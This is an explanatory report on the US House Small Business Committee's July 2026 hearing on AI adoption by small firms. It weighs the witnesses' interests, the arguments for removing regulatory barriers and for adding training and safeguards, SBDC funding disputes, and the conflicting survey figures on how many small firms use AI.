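# The House Small Business Committee's July 2026 hearing on AI adoption

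## The hearing and its background

On July 14, 2026, the Committee on Small Business of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on small firms' use of artificial intelligence (AI), titled "AI on Main Street: How AI is Shaping the Future of Small Business". Small firms use AI for jobs such as marketing, pricing, paperwork and answering customers. Much of it is generative AI, such as chatbots, which produces text, images or code on request. Both parties on the committee favored small firms' use of AI. According to Legis1, a congressional news and data service, they disagreed over how much federal guidance and protection small firms need to use it safely. Republicans wanted above all to remove barriers, while Democrats pressed for training and safeguards.

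Most federal statistics define a small business as an independent firm with fewer than 500 employees, but some of the surveys that witnesses and members quoted use different cutoffs.

Roger Williams, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, announced the hearing a week ahead in the House Committee on Small Business' *Notice of Hearing* (2026). He scheduled it for 10:00 a.m. on Tuesday, July 14, in room 2360 of the Rayburn House Office Building, though the committee's video page carries the date July 15. In its *News List*, the committee said it would examine how AI is changing small firms' operations, competitiveness and economic opportunity, and assess the barriers they face. In *Preparing CNMI Small Businesses for the Future of AI*, committee member Kimberlyn King-Hinds (2026) gave her constituents in the Northern Mariana Islands a fuller list of subjects, including why some firms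 put AI to real use while others never get past experimenting, and how AI changes the labor that small firms need.

It is unclear who led the Democrats at the hearing. A trade group, the Association for Competitive Technology, addressed its letter about the hearing to Nydia Velázquez of New York as ranking member, the committee's senior minority member. But in a June 3 statement in the committee's news feed, *Cmte Small Business (R) RSS Articles* (2026), Williams had introduced Gilbert Cisneros of California as "our Ranking Member". Cisneros also raised the concerns that dominated the Democrats' questions on July 14, according to Legis1. He may have been standing in for Velázquez, or he may have replaced her before the trade group updated its address list.

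### What the committee can do

The House refers bills on subjects including federal aid to small firms, the burden of regulation and paperwork on them, and their share of government contracts to the Small Business Committee before they reach the floor. On these subjects, the committee can question officials, subpoena witnesses and hold markups, where members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full House. It also oversees the Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that backs loans to small firms and funds advice and training for them.

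Much of AI policy lies outside the Small Business Committee's jurisdiction. A national privacy law, or a law preempting (overriding) state AI rules, would go mainly to other committees, above all Energy and Commerce. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce asked for a national privacy law at the hearing, but the committee could do little more than record the request. Another witness, France Hoang of the software company BoodleBox, asked for better support for the SBA's advice centers. That request falls only partly within the committee's jurisdiction, because the Appropriations Committee drafts the SBA's budget.

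A hearing gives members material for bills and a public occasion to press for answers. It doesn't change the law, and nobody rules on whether a witness's figures are right, so wrong figures can enter the record unchallenged. Members normally gather this material before they legislate, but the House had already passed three bills on AI and small business, two of them in January, as the business news network ASBN reported in *Congress examines AI's impact on small business growth*. By July, all three were waiting in the Senate. The hearing could supply arguments for them, but the committee no longer controlled their progress.

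The hearing does not seem to have started a longer inquiry. ASBN reported later in July that the committee had announced no follow-up hearing on AI, and Legis1 expected members to turn to oversight of existing programs rather than new legislation. The committee later announced September hearings in its *News List*, including one on energy, water and workforce needs and one on digital assets.

### The SBA and its advice centers

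Congress created the SBA in 1953. It is best known for guaranteeing bank loans, which means it covers part of the bank's loss if the borrower defaults. It writes few rules for how private firms behave and has no general power to regulate AI, but it can advise owners who are unsure about using a chatbot.

Most of that advice reaches owners through Small Business Development Centers (SBDCs), local offices, often at a university or community college, where advisers give free help with tasks such as writing business plans and applying for loans. The SBA pays part of the cost, and federal law requires the host to match the grant at least dollar for dollar with money or resources from elsewhere. SBDCs came up so often in the debate over AI because they already exist across the country and have small firms as clients, so Congress can add AI to their duties without building anything new. Without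 new money, however, advisers would have to take on that duty alongside their existing work.

The funding was in dispute on the day of the hearing. SBA Administrator Kelly Loeffler was scheduled to appear before appropriators at two o'clock that afternoon, in room 2359 of the same building, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Oversight Hearing* (2026). In *Joyce Remarks at Oversight Hearing on Small Business Administration* (2026), Representative David Joyce, an Ohio Republican, said the administration was proposing a $172 million rural fund while Congress continued to pay for separate programs for entrepreneurs. The SBDCs draw on the funding for those separate programs.

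Eight days later Williams's own committee questioned Paul Fitzpatrick, who runs the SBA's Office of Entrepreneurial Development. That office oversees counseling and training, including the SBDC program. Fitzpatrick was not on the witness list for July 14, though he was arguably the more useful witness on whether the centers could teach AI.

### The witnesses and their interests

The House Committee on Small Business listed four witnesses but did not say which party had invited each one. By custom, the majority chooses most of the witnesses and the minority chooses at least one.

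Crenshaw is senior vice president of the Chamber's Technology Engagement Center. The Chamber is the country's largest business lobby and speaks for large companies as well as small ones. On its page *Chamber Technology Engagement Center*, the Chamber says the center's job is to promote technology's role in the economy and argue for policies that favor growth. At a June 30 hearing on emerging technologies, the Chamber warned against a "patchwork" of privacy and AI laws, as TechInformed reported in *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption*. Crenshaw was still asking for "regulatory certainty" in August, in a statement the Chamber published in *U.S. Chamber, San Jose Chamber Host Representative Liccardo for Roundtable*.

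The Chamber also supplied much of the evidence. Williams said that 82 percent of small firms using AI had added workers over the past year, a figure that matches the Chamber's own 2025 survey. The survey may be accurate, but the chairman's case and the Chamber's testimony were not independent sources on that point.

Hoang is the founder and chief executive of BoodleBox, which sells an online workspace where teams use AI models from several developers. In a press release, BoodleBox (2026) said it had more than 120,000 users, including educators, students and professionals, at over 1,300 schools and enterprises. The House's administrative office has approved the product for congressional staff, who are therefore potential users. Hoang told the committee about his evacuation from Vietnam as a child in 1975 and his service in the Army's Special Forces. He then asked for real support for SBDCs,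 protection for small firms' data, and rules that small firms can afford to follow. BoodleBox promotes its privacy protections and markets itself to people who are learning to use AI, so the first two would probably help its sales. They would also help many small firms, and the Chamber shared his concern about the cost of complying with rules.

Hoang also gave examples from outside his company. He described how Detroit firms use AI with help from a University of Michigan program that combines AI tools with human coaching, as the program reported in *DNEP Featured in Congressional Testimony before House Small Business Committee* (2026).

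Anthony Qaiyum is president of Merz Apothecary, a Chicago pharmacy and retailer that dates from 1875. He was the only one of the four witnesses who runs an ordinary shop rather than a technology company or a policy organization. As a possible customer, he gains if AI tools are cheap and reliable, and loses if they go wrong or if the rules are expensive to follow.

Chike Aguh heads innovation and strategy at the Kapor Center, an organization in Oakland, California, that works to widen access to technology jobs and capital for groups the industry has left out. He was previously chief innovation officer at the Department of Labor under President Biden. The Kapor Center has an institutional interest in public programs that spread AI skills beyond well-funded firms, but unlike BoodleBox, it does not sell AI software to small businesses.

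As a partial check, House rules require witnesses from outside government to disclose federal grants and contracts related to the hearing's subject, payments from foreign governments, and any position they hold in an organization with an interest in the hearing.

No SBA official testified, nor did anyone from an SBDC. Some companies with a financial stake in the issue didn't testify either, though they can also reach members by lobbying. Legis1's preview of the hearing pointed to Intuit, which sells accounting and tax software to millions of small firms and had reported more than $1 million in lobbying since early 2025, and to Upwork, a freelance marketplace that had filed four lobbying disclosures in a year on AI training and small business.

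Groups can also submit a written statement for the record, which the committee adds to the hearing's published file. ACT (2026), the trade group that wrote to Williams and Velázquez, submitted one on July 21. It represents small and medium-sized technology companies, many of which both build and use AI products. Its requests went well beyond what a shop owner would need. It asked for a single federal AI standard and for quicker merger reviews, arguing that founders of small technology firms often count on selling to a larger company.

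### Federal AI policy in July 2026

The hearing took place a year and a half after the White House changed direction on AI policy. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful AI models to report safety-test results to the government and directed federal agencies to work on risks such as discrimination and fraud. It also directed the Small Business Administration to steer some of its existing grant and prize money toward AI. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

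Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the stated goal of federal policy. Agencies had to review their actions under the Biden order and suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered that goal. The order also gave White House advisers 180 days to write a plan, which the administration published in July 2025 as America's AI Action Plan.

The plan contains more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. Two parts are relevant to small firms. It calls for the Treasury to clarify that employers can treat many AI courses as tax-free educational assistance for their workers. It also calls for agencies that distribute AI-related funds to consider whether a state's AI rules would make the money less effective. This puts pressure on state legislatures but does not override their laws. An executive order cannot override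 them on its own authority either.

Legis1 called this a sharp reversal, and it was one for federal agencies and the largest AI developers. It changed much less for small firms that only use AI, because the Biden order had placed few direct duties on them and the Trump order removed few. In July 2026, a restaurant that screened job applicants with AI software still had to obey the same federal discrimination law as before, plus any requirements its state had added. The more tangible federal offer to small firms was the Main Street AI Accelerator, a new SBA program that was expanding access to AI.

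### Earlier work on AI

The committee debated and voted on two AI bills at a markup on November 18, 2025, eight months before the July hearing (House Committee on Small Business, 2025). The Legis1 preview's description of the hearing as the first formal examination of AI's effects on small enterprises is therefore too strong.

The July hearing appears to be the House Committee on Small Business's first in this Congress devoted to AI. No hearing on the committee's calendar from February 2025, when the current Congress began its work, to April 2026 had AI in its title, and neither did any it announced for June 2026. The nearest subjects were federal research grants for small firms (February 2025), rural broadband and online video businesses (both September 2025), and career and technical education (February 2026). AI may well have come up at any of these, since a title is a crude guide to what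 members ask. The calendar of one Congress cannot show whether the July hearing was the committee's first ever on AI.

### The public record

The committee posts video of the hearing on its website and YouTube channel. It also published a press release and Williams's opening statement "as prepared for delivery", which may differ from what he said in the room. Hoang's full written testimony and ACT's letter are public. House rules require committees to post the other witnesses' written statements no later than a day after they testify.

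The Government Publishing Office prints the official transcript months after a hearing. The transcript of the committee's January 22, 2026, hearing, *Local Ownership, National Brands* (2026), was available by May. No transcript of the AI hearing appears to have come out by early December. Printed transcripts usually include the questions that members send to witnesses after the hearing, along with the answers, so any from this hearing are probably not yet public.

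No transcript is available yet, so the video is the only complete record of the members' questions and the witnesses' answers. Most quotations in circulation were chosen by interested parties. BoodleBox, for instance, published only parts of Hoang's answer to a question from Derek Tran, a California Democrat.

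## The case for removing barriers

Williams opened the hearing by saying that AI was "no longer something reserved for big tech companies and Fortune 500 boardrooms," ASBN reported. He said that nearly three-quarters of small businesses use AI in some form, more than triple the share three years earlier, and that they are closing the technology gap with large corporations faster than in any previous wave of innovation. According to Legis1, Republicans took this speed as a reason not to add compliance requirements.

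A technology can spread quickly and still need rules, so speed alone doesn't support that conclusion. Together, Williams, Crenshaw and the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT) make a fuller argument. AI lets a small firm do work that it could not afford to hire people for. Firms are adopting it quickly, and those that do tend to grow. Complying with a new rule can cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one, so the burden is far heavier relative to its revenue. On this argument, Congress should avoid new duties, replace the many state standards with one national standard, and let companies compete to supply the tools.

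### Work a small firm could not afford to hire for

A large company has marketers, lawyers and analysts, but in a firm of five, the owner does most of that work or nobody does. A chatbot subscription costs a few hundred dollars a year, far less than a part-time employee. Crenshaw said in an August statement from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that AI lets companies with little start-up money "hang up a digital shingle."

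Owners gave members of Congress more specific examples in October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reported in *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (2026). Traci Tapani, co-president of Wyoming Machine, had used AI to turn a scan of a seven-year-old shipping document into an editable spreadsheet in about a minute. Retyping it would have taken about an hour. At PolyScience, AI searches the top engineers' emails so that support staff can answer highly technical questions and the engineers can work on new products. Alloy Precision Technologies, an Ohio company, uses AI in every department, for tasks including finding suppliers, writing grant applications and recruiting.

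The Chamber picked these owners, so their stories show what AI can do for a small firm but not how often it does. The Federal Reserve's survey of small employers, meaning firms with 1 to 499 employees, is better evidence because the Fed isn't lobbying on AI rules. Nearly half of the firms used AI, and 71 percent of those said it had raised their productivity, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In *Welcome remarks* at a small business symposium, Governor Lisa Cook called this the opposite of the conventional wisdom that large firms have the advantage in deploying AI. The survey can't support that comparison because it covers only small firms. It also records what owners believe about their productivity, which is less reliable than measuring output per hour.

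### Adoption and growth

Crenshaw gave a lower adoption figure than Williams, 58 percent, but his counted only generative AI. He said that even among retailers, restaurants and other brick-and-mortar businesses, about half use it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also reports that small firms using AI are at least seven percentage points more likely than other small firms to report growth in sales, profit and workforce. Of those using AI, 78 percent said limiting their access to it would slow their growth.

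These figures fit the claim that AI helps firms grow, but they don't establish it. A firm with rising sales has more money to spend on new software and more work to give it, so some gap between users and non-users would exist even if AI had no effect on growth.

Rapid adoption also weakens the rest of the argument, because if most small firms took up AI under the rules in force in July 2026, those rules can't have been stopping many of them. The best reply is that the danger lies in future rules. ACT cites a count of more than 1,100 AI-related bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, and Crenshaw told the committee that about a third of the small firms not using generative AI point to regulatory uncertainty. An owner has little reason to rebuild the business around a tool that may soon bring legal duties. Still, state legislators introduce many more bills than they pass, so the 2025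 count is a poor guide to how many laws a small firm will face.

The phrase "removing barriers" is slightly misleading, because few federal rules apply specifically to a small firm's use of AI and Congress has little to repeal. In practice, supporters of this position want Congress to add no new requirements and to override those that states have added.

### Why compliance costs fall hardest on small firms

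To comply with a new AI law, a firm has to find out whether the law covers its software, write a policy, train someone to follow it and keep records. Much of this work takes about as long for a small firm as for a large one. Economists call such costs fixed, because they don't rise with how much a firm produces or sells.

Suppose a law costs $20,000 a year in legal advice and paperwork for any firm that uses AI in hiring. One firm has 5 employees and another has 5,000. Both take in $200,000 per employee and keep 5 percent of revenue as profit. These figures are illustrative.

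| | Firm of 5 | Firm of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Compliance bill | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Bill as a share of revenue | 2% | 0.002% |
| Profit before the bill | $50,000 | $50 million |
| Bill as a share of profit | 40% | 0.04% |

The large firm would probably pay more than $20,000, because it uses more AI systems and has more to document. But even a bill 50 times as large, at $1 million, would be only 0.1 percent of its revenue, a twentieth of the share the small firm would pay.

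The law could also change which firms use AI at all. If the hiring software saves the small firm $15,000 a year and the law adds $20,000 to its cost, the owner does better to drop it. The large firm saves far more from similar software and keeps it. The law would then widen the gap between the two firms, the opposite of what most of its supporters would want.

Williams made a simpler version of the point at a June 3 hearing on defense contractors, where he said that for small firms, "every dollar spent on compliance is a dollar not spent on ..." according to the House Committee on Small Business. He was talking about federal contracting rules, but the same tradeoff applies to AI.

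How much a law costs small firms depends on how legislators write it. They can exempt firms below a certain size or require less of them. They can also place the duty on the company that develops the software, which then does the work once for thousands of customers and spreads the cost across them. This would help a restaurant or a pharmacy, but it would be less welcome to the small developers in ACT. ACT asks policymakers to clarify how responsibility is divided among the companies that build, sell and use AI, and it opposes uniform mandates that weigh heavily on small developers.

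### What the Chamber asks of legislators

The Chamber's senior vice president, Tom Sullivan, wants AI regulation to be "risk-based and gap-filling." Legislators would write a new rule only where existing law, such as the law on fraud or discrimination, doesn't already deal with a harm. The strictest rules would apply to the uses that can do the most damage. Under this approach, Tapani's spreadsheet would need no new rule, but Alloy's use of AI in recruitment might if discrimination law left a gap.

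Crenshaw argues for restraint partly by comparing AI to the internet. In a statement from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), he said AI could benefit consumers and workers much as the internet had spurred e-commerce, and he called for "freedom and innovation, not heavy-handed regulation."

The Chamber's objections became more precise in October 2026, when the New York City Council was considering a package of AI bills. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argued on the Chamber's behalf that the bills defined terms such as "chatbot" so broadly that they could cover routine customer-service software. Some bills would require firms to meet standards that had not yet been written. The package also combined civil penalties, private lawsuits, whistleblower bounties and possible criminal penalties. Small firms would struggle to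 estimate their costs under such rules. But these are mostly drafting faults, which a council could correct while still imposing duties.

Crenshaw wanted Congress to pass the SECURE Data Act, a privacy law, as part of a wider call for clear national frameworks. In a U.S. Chamber of Commerce statement (2025), he had already praised President Trump's December 2025 executive order against the "patchwork" of state AI laws and urged Congress to make a national policy permanent. The fixed-cost argument partly supports his position. A firm that sells online in ten states may have to pay for some of the same legal work ten times, but a bakery with customers in one state would save little from uniform rules.

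A single national standard would spare firms the cost of dealing with different rules, but it could still be strict. The cost of complying would depend on the duties Congress put in it. ACT asks for a standard that is both single and "minimally burdensome."

### ACT's statement of July 21

ACT gave the committee the broadest version of the case, but too late for members to question its figures in the room.

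ACT's main evidence is a comparison with Europe. It says that 62 percent of small and medium-sized US technology firms actively use AI and 45 percent have fully integrated it into their work. Among small US technology firms, 91 percent report savings, with a median cost reduction of 10.7 percent. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, only half of startups actively use AI. ACT blames a "regulate first, innovate later" approach, which it says delays access to the most advanced models. It estimates that this delay costs $109,000 to $375,000 per firm each year through late product launches and missed efficiency gains.

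The American and European adoption figures come from ACT's own survey, published in October 2025 as *The Hidden Cost of AI Regulations for EU and UK Startups and SMEs*, and the statement cites no other source for the losses. ACT attributes the gap in use, about 12 points, to "regulatory design choices" rather than technical capacity. But European startups also differ from American ones in access to venture capital and home market size, and a survey of who uses AI can't separate these causes. ACT's explanation is weaker still because it treats Britain and the EU as one case. When the survey came out, the EU had its AI Act, though most of the duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, while Britain had no general AI law. European rules may well have delayed some products, but ACT's comparison doesn't show that they account for the gap.

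ACT's requests mostly concern firms that build AI. It wants quicker merger reviews, and it wants antitrust agencies to intervene only when there is evidence of harm to competition. It says that acquisitions make up more than 90 percent of startup exits, in which founders and investors get their money out. Significant US merger investigations averaged 12.3 months in 2025, compared with 8.1 months in 2011–2016. ACT argues that long and uncertain reviews lower the value of all small technology firms, including those so small that their sale wouldn't have to be reported. That is plausible, because investors pay less for a company that will be hard to sell. But if a large company buys up the small rivals to its own AI product, shops that buy AI tools may end up with fewer choices and higher prices.

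ACT also defends the free or low-cost access to AI development platforms that large technology companies give startups, and argues that competition policy should not penalize it. ACT has a stake in how Congress treats those companies. It confirmed to Bloomberg in 2022 that more than half of its funding came from Apple.

ACT asks Congress for long-term funding for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a National Science Foundation program that gives researchers access to data, models and computing power. It puts the cost at $2.25 billion over six years. It also wants more authority for federal agencies to approve interstate transmission lines, faster development of nuclear power, and limits on state rules that heavily burden data centers. Finally, it backs a Senate bill, S. 1269, to make international meetings on technical standards more accessible to small American firms,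 which can rarely spare the staff to attend them abroad.

Finally, ACT supports the Small AI Innovators Empowerment Act (H.R. 7968), which it describes as bipartisan. The bill would have the Department of Commerce work with the SBA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to study the problems small AI businesses have in raising capital, dealing with regulation and recruiting. The bill fits ACT's position because a study places no duty on anyone. The study might also produce better evidence on compliance costs than the surveys ACT and the Chamber now rely on.

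### The federal role its supporters accept

This side most readily accepts a federal role in training. Crenshaw pointed the committee to two of the bills waiting in the Senate, the AI for Main Street Act and the AI-WISE Act, which would have SBDCs expand AI counseling and training. Williams said the committee and the SBA planned to keep expanding AI education for small businesses, according to ASBN. King-Hinds, a Republican, asked the witnesses what Congress should invest in to prepare workers for AI. ACT wants Congress to pass the NSF AI Education Act, which would pay for scholarships, fellowships and centers of excellence.

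The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also offers free AI courses, with support from Google's philanthropy, and aims to reach 40,000 small businesses. This fits the view that the market can supply much of what owners need, though Google sells AI tools and stands to gain when more owners learn to use them.

This side does not object to every federal standard, either. ACT wants agencies to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. Marty Durbin, the Chamber's senior vice president for policy, told another House panel in June that companies need clear rules on governing AI-related data, TechInformed reported. The kind of national privacy law the Chamber supports would place duties on many companies.

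The fixed-cost argument gives supporters a good reason to accept federal research on AI tools. An owner who wants to know whether a chatbot is accurate enough for customers, or what happens to the data typed into it, has to spend time finding out. That time is also a fixed cost, and it burdens the smallest firms most even if Congress passes no AI law. If a federal agency did the research once and published the answers, every small firm could save some of that time.

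## The case for training and safeguards

The argument for training and safeguards also starts from the time an owner needs to find out whether an AI tool is any good. France Hoang of BoodleBox told the committee that for many small companies, training, confidence in the technology, and governance are now bigger obstacles than access to AI, as Lagonsin reported in *Small firms need AI training, not just access, says Hoang* (2026). For a small firm, governance mostly means deciding who may use AI and for what.

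Williams's figure supports the case for training. If nearly three-quarters of small firms already use AI, few can be shut out of it, and what matters is how well they use it. Official figures on AI use are much lower, which weakens the point somewhat, but a basic chatbot is still free or cheap. Jordan Crenshaw's testimony for the Chamber of Commerce also supports the case. He said that among small firms that haven't adopted generative AI, about a third aren't sure how it applies to their business and roughly one in five can't find workers trained to use it, ASBN reported. The unsure group is about as large as the group citing regulatory uncertainty.

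### Cisneros's concerns

Representative Gilbert Cisneros, a California Democrat, raised four problems, according to Legis1. Chatbots hallucinate, producing false statements in the same confident tone as true ones. Algorithms can be biased, for instance by ranking equally qualified job applicants differently by race or sex. Companies may, without disclosing it, resell customer data that a firm enters into an AI model. Uneven access to knowledge about AI could widen the gap between well-resourced and underserved businesses. Cisneros called for AI literacy resources led by the SBA.

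Legis1 paraphrases Cisneros without quoting him, so its summary is more reliable on which subjects he raised than on how strongly he spoke about them or which companies he meant when he talked about resale.

Republicans argued in reply against new compliance requirements, but the only remedy that Legis1 attributes to Cisneros, an SBA guide or course, wouldn't impose any on firms. The two sides seriously disagree only about problems that advice can't fix, including some on Cisneros's list.

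### Why owners struggle to judge AI tools

AI is harder to judge than a new oven, which a baker can test by baking in it. A small firm gains most from AI in work it could not afford to hire for, such as drafting a contract or working out what tax it owes in another state, but this is usually the work the owner is least able to check. A bookkeeper would notice a wrong tax rate in a chatbot's answer, but an owner who asked the chatbot because the firm has no bookkeeper probably wouldn't.

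Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are the usual example. A chatbot's factual answers only partly fit, because a business owner with some time can check the ones that matter. Bias in hiring software fits better, because a shop that hires two people a year will never see a pattern of discrimination in its own records, though the company that sells the software to thousands of shops could. Undisclosed resale of data fits completely, because a chatbot works just as well whether or not its provider sells what customers type.

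Markets tend to work badly when buyers can't tell a careful tool from a careless one, because buyers won't pay extra for care and sellers have little reason to spend money on it. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects competition to supply small firms with good tools. Competition does help somewhat, because banks and hospitals test software before they buy it, and a florist who uses the same product benefits from their testing. But the florist may well be using the free version, and AI companies often reserve their stronger data protections for business plans.

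Training deals with only part of this. An adviser can teach an owner to check a chatbot's figures and leave customers' names out of prompts, but no course will let an owner detect bias from two hires a year or discover a secret sale of data. For those problems, someone with more information has to test the product, or the law has to make the seller disclose what it does. That duty could fall on the software company alone and leave the shop with no paperwork, so fixed compliance costs are a weak objection to it.

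### Why a mistake can hurt a small firm more

The two illustrative firms introduced earlier have 5 and 5,000 employees and annual profits of $50,000 and $50 million. In this example, each task a firm gives to AI carries a 5 percent chance per year of a $30,000 mistake, such as a badly wrong quote for a construction job. The small firm uses AI for one such task and the large firm for 1,000.

| | Firm of 5 | Firm of 5,000 |
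|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $1,500 | $1.5 million |
| Average loss as a share of profit | 3% | 3% |
| Mistakes in a bad year | 1 | 64 |
| Loss in a bad year | $30,000 | $1.92 million |
| Bad-year loss as a share of profit | 60% | 3.8% |

On average, AI mistakes cost both firms the same share of profit. But the large firm makes about 50 a year and rarely as many as 64, so it can budget for them. The small firm makes no mistakes in 19 years out of 20, on average, but in the other year it loses more than half its profit, which a firm with little cash in reserve may not survive.

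The table makes the large firm look slightly better off than it is, because it assumes that mistakes happen independently. If all 1,000 tasks depend on one faulty product, they could all go wrong at once.

A better objection is that employees and tired owners misquote jobs too, so AI adds to a firm's risk only if it makes more mistakes than the person who would otherwise do the work, or mistakes that are more expensive or harder to catch. The arithmetic shows why a given mistake hurts a small firm more, but it isn't evidence that AI makes mistakes more common.

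### How uneven knowledge could widen gaps

When the House debated the AI for Main Street Act, one of the bills on AI training, a supporter warned that small firms would "get left behind" by larger competitors with bigger budgets and in-house technology teams, according to the record on GovInfo. The supporter wanted Small Business Development Centers to help owners evaluate and adopt AI tools safely.

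Cisneros also worried about a divide among small firms. An owner with a technically minded friend, or the money for a consultant, quickly finds out which tools are worth having and can use the time she saves to learn more. An owner without either avoids AI or learns by making expensive mistakes. If AI is worth as much as Williams and the Chamber believe, this difference in knowledge will become a difference in income, so this part of the case is stronger the more optimistic one is about AI.

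AI could also narrow the gap. A chatbot gives owners who have no consultant some of the same advice at almost no cost. And training may not reach the people it is for. Owners who can leave the shop for an afternoon class are likely to be better off than those who can't, so a program that waits for owners to come to it could widen the gap. Much depends on outreach, which the AI for Main Street Act includes among the centers' duties alongside counseling and training.

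The Kapor Center also works on this issue. Its witness, the former Biden official Chike Aguh, was probably the Democrats' choice. Legis1, ASBN and Lagonsin all omit his testimony, so the news coverage includes little of the argument about inequality.

### Hoang's cars and roads

Representative Derek Tran, a California Democrat, asked Hoang about readiness for AI. Tran already knew the advice centers. A House Committee on Small Business transcript shows that he gave one of the two opening statements at an earlier subcommittee hearing where the director of Missouri's SBDC testified.

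Hoang answered that people think of AI as "a faster car", a way to speed up what they already do. He thought the key to adoption was "to rethink the roads", which means asking where the business wants to go. A furniture shop, for example, might use a chatbot to halve the time it takes to answer customers' emails about late deliveries. If the owner first asked why so many customers were writing, she might use AI to predict delivery dates and post them online, and most of the emails would stop.

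This has good historical support. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that electric motors did little for the productivity of American factories until owners redesigned the buildings around them, which took decades. His argument also suggests that a short course on writing prompts won't achieve much. Rethinking a business takes someone who knows it, and an owner can get more help with that from an adviser who sits down with them than from a video. The Detroit program that Hoang described uses human coaches for this.

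Hoang used the same image in the first of his three requests, when he urged Congress to "fund the roads, not just the cars." This time the roads meant publicly funded help, because he wanted SBDCs to have the means to offer real training and support. Congress can pay for advisers, but only the owner can redesign the business, and more money for advisers won't help an owner who just wants faster tools.

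He divided AI literacy into three parts: expertise in the field where a person works, practical command of AI tools, and human skills, such as critical thinking and communication, which he considered more important than ever. Expertise is the most useful part of this definition because it explains why someone who uses a chatbot well can still accept a wrong answer about sales tax. The need for expertise also limits what AI training can do, since an SBDC cannot give a florist an accountant's knowledge.

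Hoang wanted colleges and universities to do more of the teaching, just before people enter the workforce, and he called for closer cooperation between government, universities and industry. That would help future employees and founders but do little for a shop owner who left school 30 years ago. It would probably also help BoodleBox, which sells its AI workspace to schools, so lawmakers have reason to weigh this recommendation more carefully than his support for SBDCs, from which the company would benefit less directly.

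### Protecting data without shutting out small firms

In his second request, Hoang asked Congress to protect small firms' data. He argued that owners may not adopt AI at all if they fear that using it means "giving their work away."

If he is right, Williams's choice between removing barriers and adding requirements is partly false, because distrust is itself a barrier and a requirement might remove it. Federal law, for example, limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized charges to $50. The rule burdens card issuers, but it probably made people more willing to use credit cards. A law that barred AI companies from selling what business customers type, or at least required them to disclose such sales, could work similarly. Whether it would raise adoption much depends on how many owners avoid AI because of concerns about data rather than lack of time or interest.

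In his third request, Hoang sided with the chairman. He warned that "compliance that only the giants can afford" would hand AI to big companies and lock out the firms that need it most. Republicans, the Chamber and ACT make the same fixed-cost argument, but Hoang also wanted public money and data protection.

The second and third requests are in some tension, because protecting data takes rules that somebody has to comply with. Placing the duty on companies that sell AI would spare the shops that use it, but not small developers. Congress could exempt small developers, but data typed into their products would still need protection. The interests of small firms that build AI and small firms that use it diverge on this issue, so a lawmaker who promises to protect "small business" has to specify which group they mean.

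### Support from both parties, and a dispute over money

Training appeals to members of both parties. When King-Hinds, a Republican, asked about preparing workers for AI, she assumed that Congress should invest something, which puts her closer to Cisneros than a split between deregulators and regulators would suggest. In her newsletter, she called AI adoption an "inevitable factor" in the future success of small businesses and promised to push for policies that benefit local workers as well as firms. Each of the two AI training bills that the House passed has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor.

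Dan Grech had already asked the committee for much of what Hoang requested. In his December 2023 *Testimony to the House Committee on Small Business*, he called for federally funded training and for a small-business voice in the regulation of generative AI. Like Hoang, Grech worked in a business that such funding might help, since his company, BizHack Academy, sells marketing training to small firms.

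The sharper dispute is over whether the SBA is funding the advice it already offers. Nydia Velázquez, identified as ranking member in the committee Democrats' 2026 releases, has pressed this point repeatedly. In January she demanded that the agency release money Congress had approved for SCORE, a network of volunteer business mentors. The committee Democrats' news page lists no statement from her on the AI hearing, so her position on AI training has to be inferred from her work on the SBA.

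Velázquez accused the SBA of stonewalling the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which had asked which SBA systems members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) could enter and what controls were in place. Those systems hold sensitive information about small businesses. The SBA needs to answer those questions convincingly because it is supposed to teach owners to guard their data.

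At an appropriations hearing, Steny Hoyer, a Maryland Democrat, questioned SBA Administrator Kelly Loeffler about funds that Congress had appropriated for SBDCs and similar programs, asking why there were fewer resources than Congress had thought necessary, according to his office. *National Small Business Week 2026* (2026), from the House Committee on Small Business Democratic Staff, lists $10 million owed to SCORE and nearly $14 million owed to Women's Business Centers for services in fiscal 2025, along with late payments to SBDCs. The consequences it lists include a 20 percent drop in SCORE mentoring sessions and lost assistance for 325,000 SBDC clients. These numbers come from party talking points and deserve some caution, especially the client count. But if the centers are being paid late, a new duty to teach AI would come at a bad time.

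## How many small businesses use AI

How much AI training the advice centers would have to provide depends partly on how many small firms already use AI, and the figures cited around the hearing varied widely. Williams put the share at nearly three-quarters, Crenshaw gave 58 percent for generative AI, and ASBN's report on the hearing included a federal figure of 8.8 percent. The numbers differ mainly because researchers asked different groups of firms different questions. The best evidence from mid-2026 is that about one in five firms with employees had used AI in the previous two weeks. Many more use it occasionally.

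### Where the figures come from

Williams's source is unknown, as neither Legis1 nor ASBN named a survey. Legis1 put the starting point of his three-year comparison at about one in five, close to the 23 percent for 2023 in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Empowering Small Business Report* (2025). Three times 23 is 69, so "nearly three-quarters" would fit his claim that the share had more than tripled. But the Chamber's figure for 2025 was only 58 percent, so his later figure probably came from another source.

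Several private surveys from early 2026 found that about three-quarters of small businesses used AI. WICPA, a Wisconsin accountants' association, reported 74 percent among 610 owners in *Most small business owners are 'happy' with AI advances, survey finds* (2026). Goldman Sachs reported 76 percent in *Ninety-three percent report positive business impact*. Small Business Expo, which runs trade shows, found 71.4 percent among 693 owners in February. Intuit found that more than three-quarters of US small and midsize businesses used AI regularly by January, up from fewer than half in mid-2024, according to the Star-Telegram.

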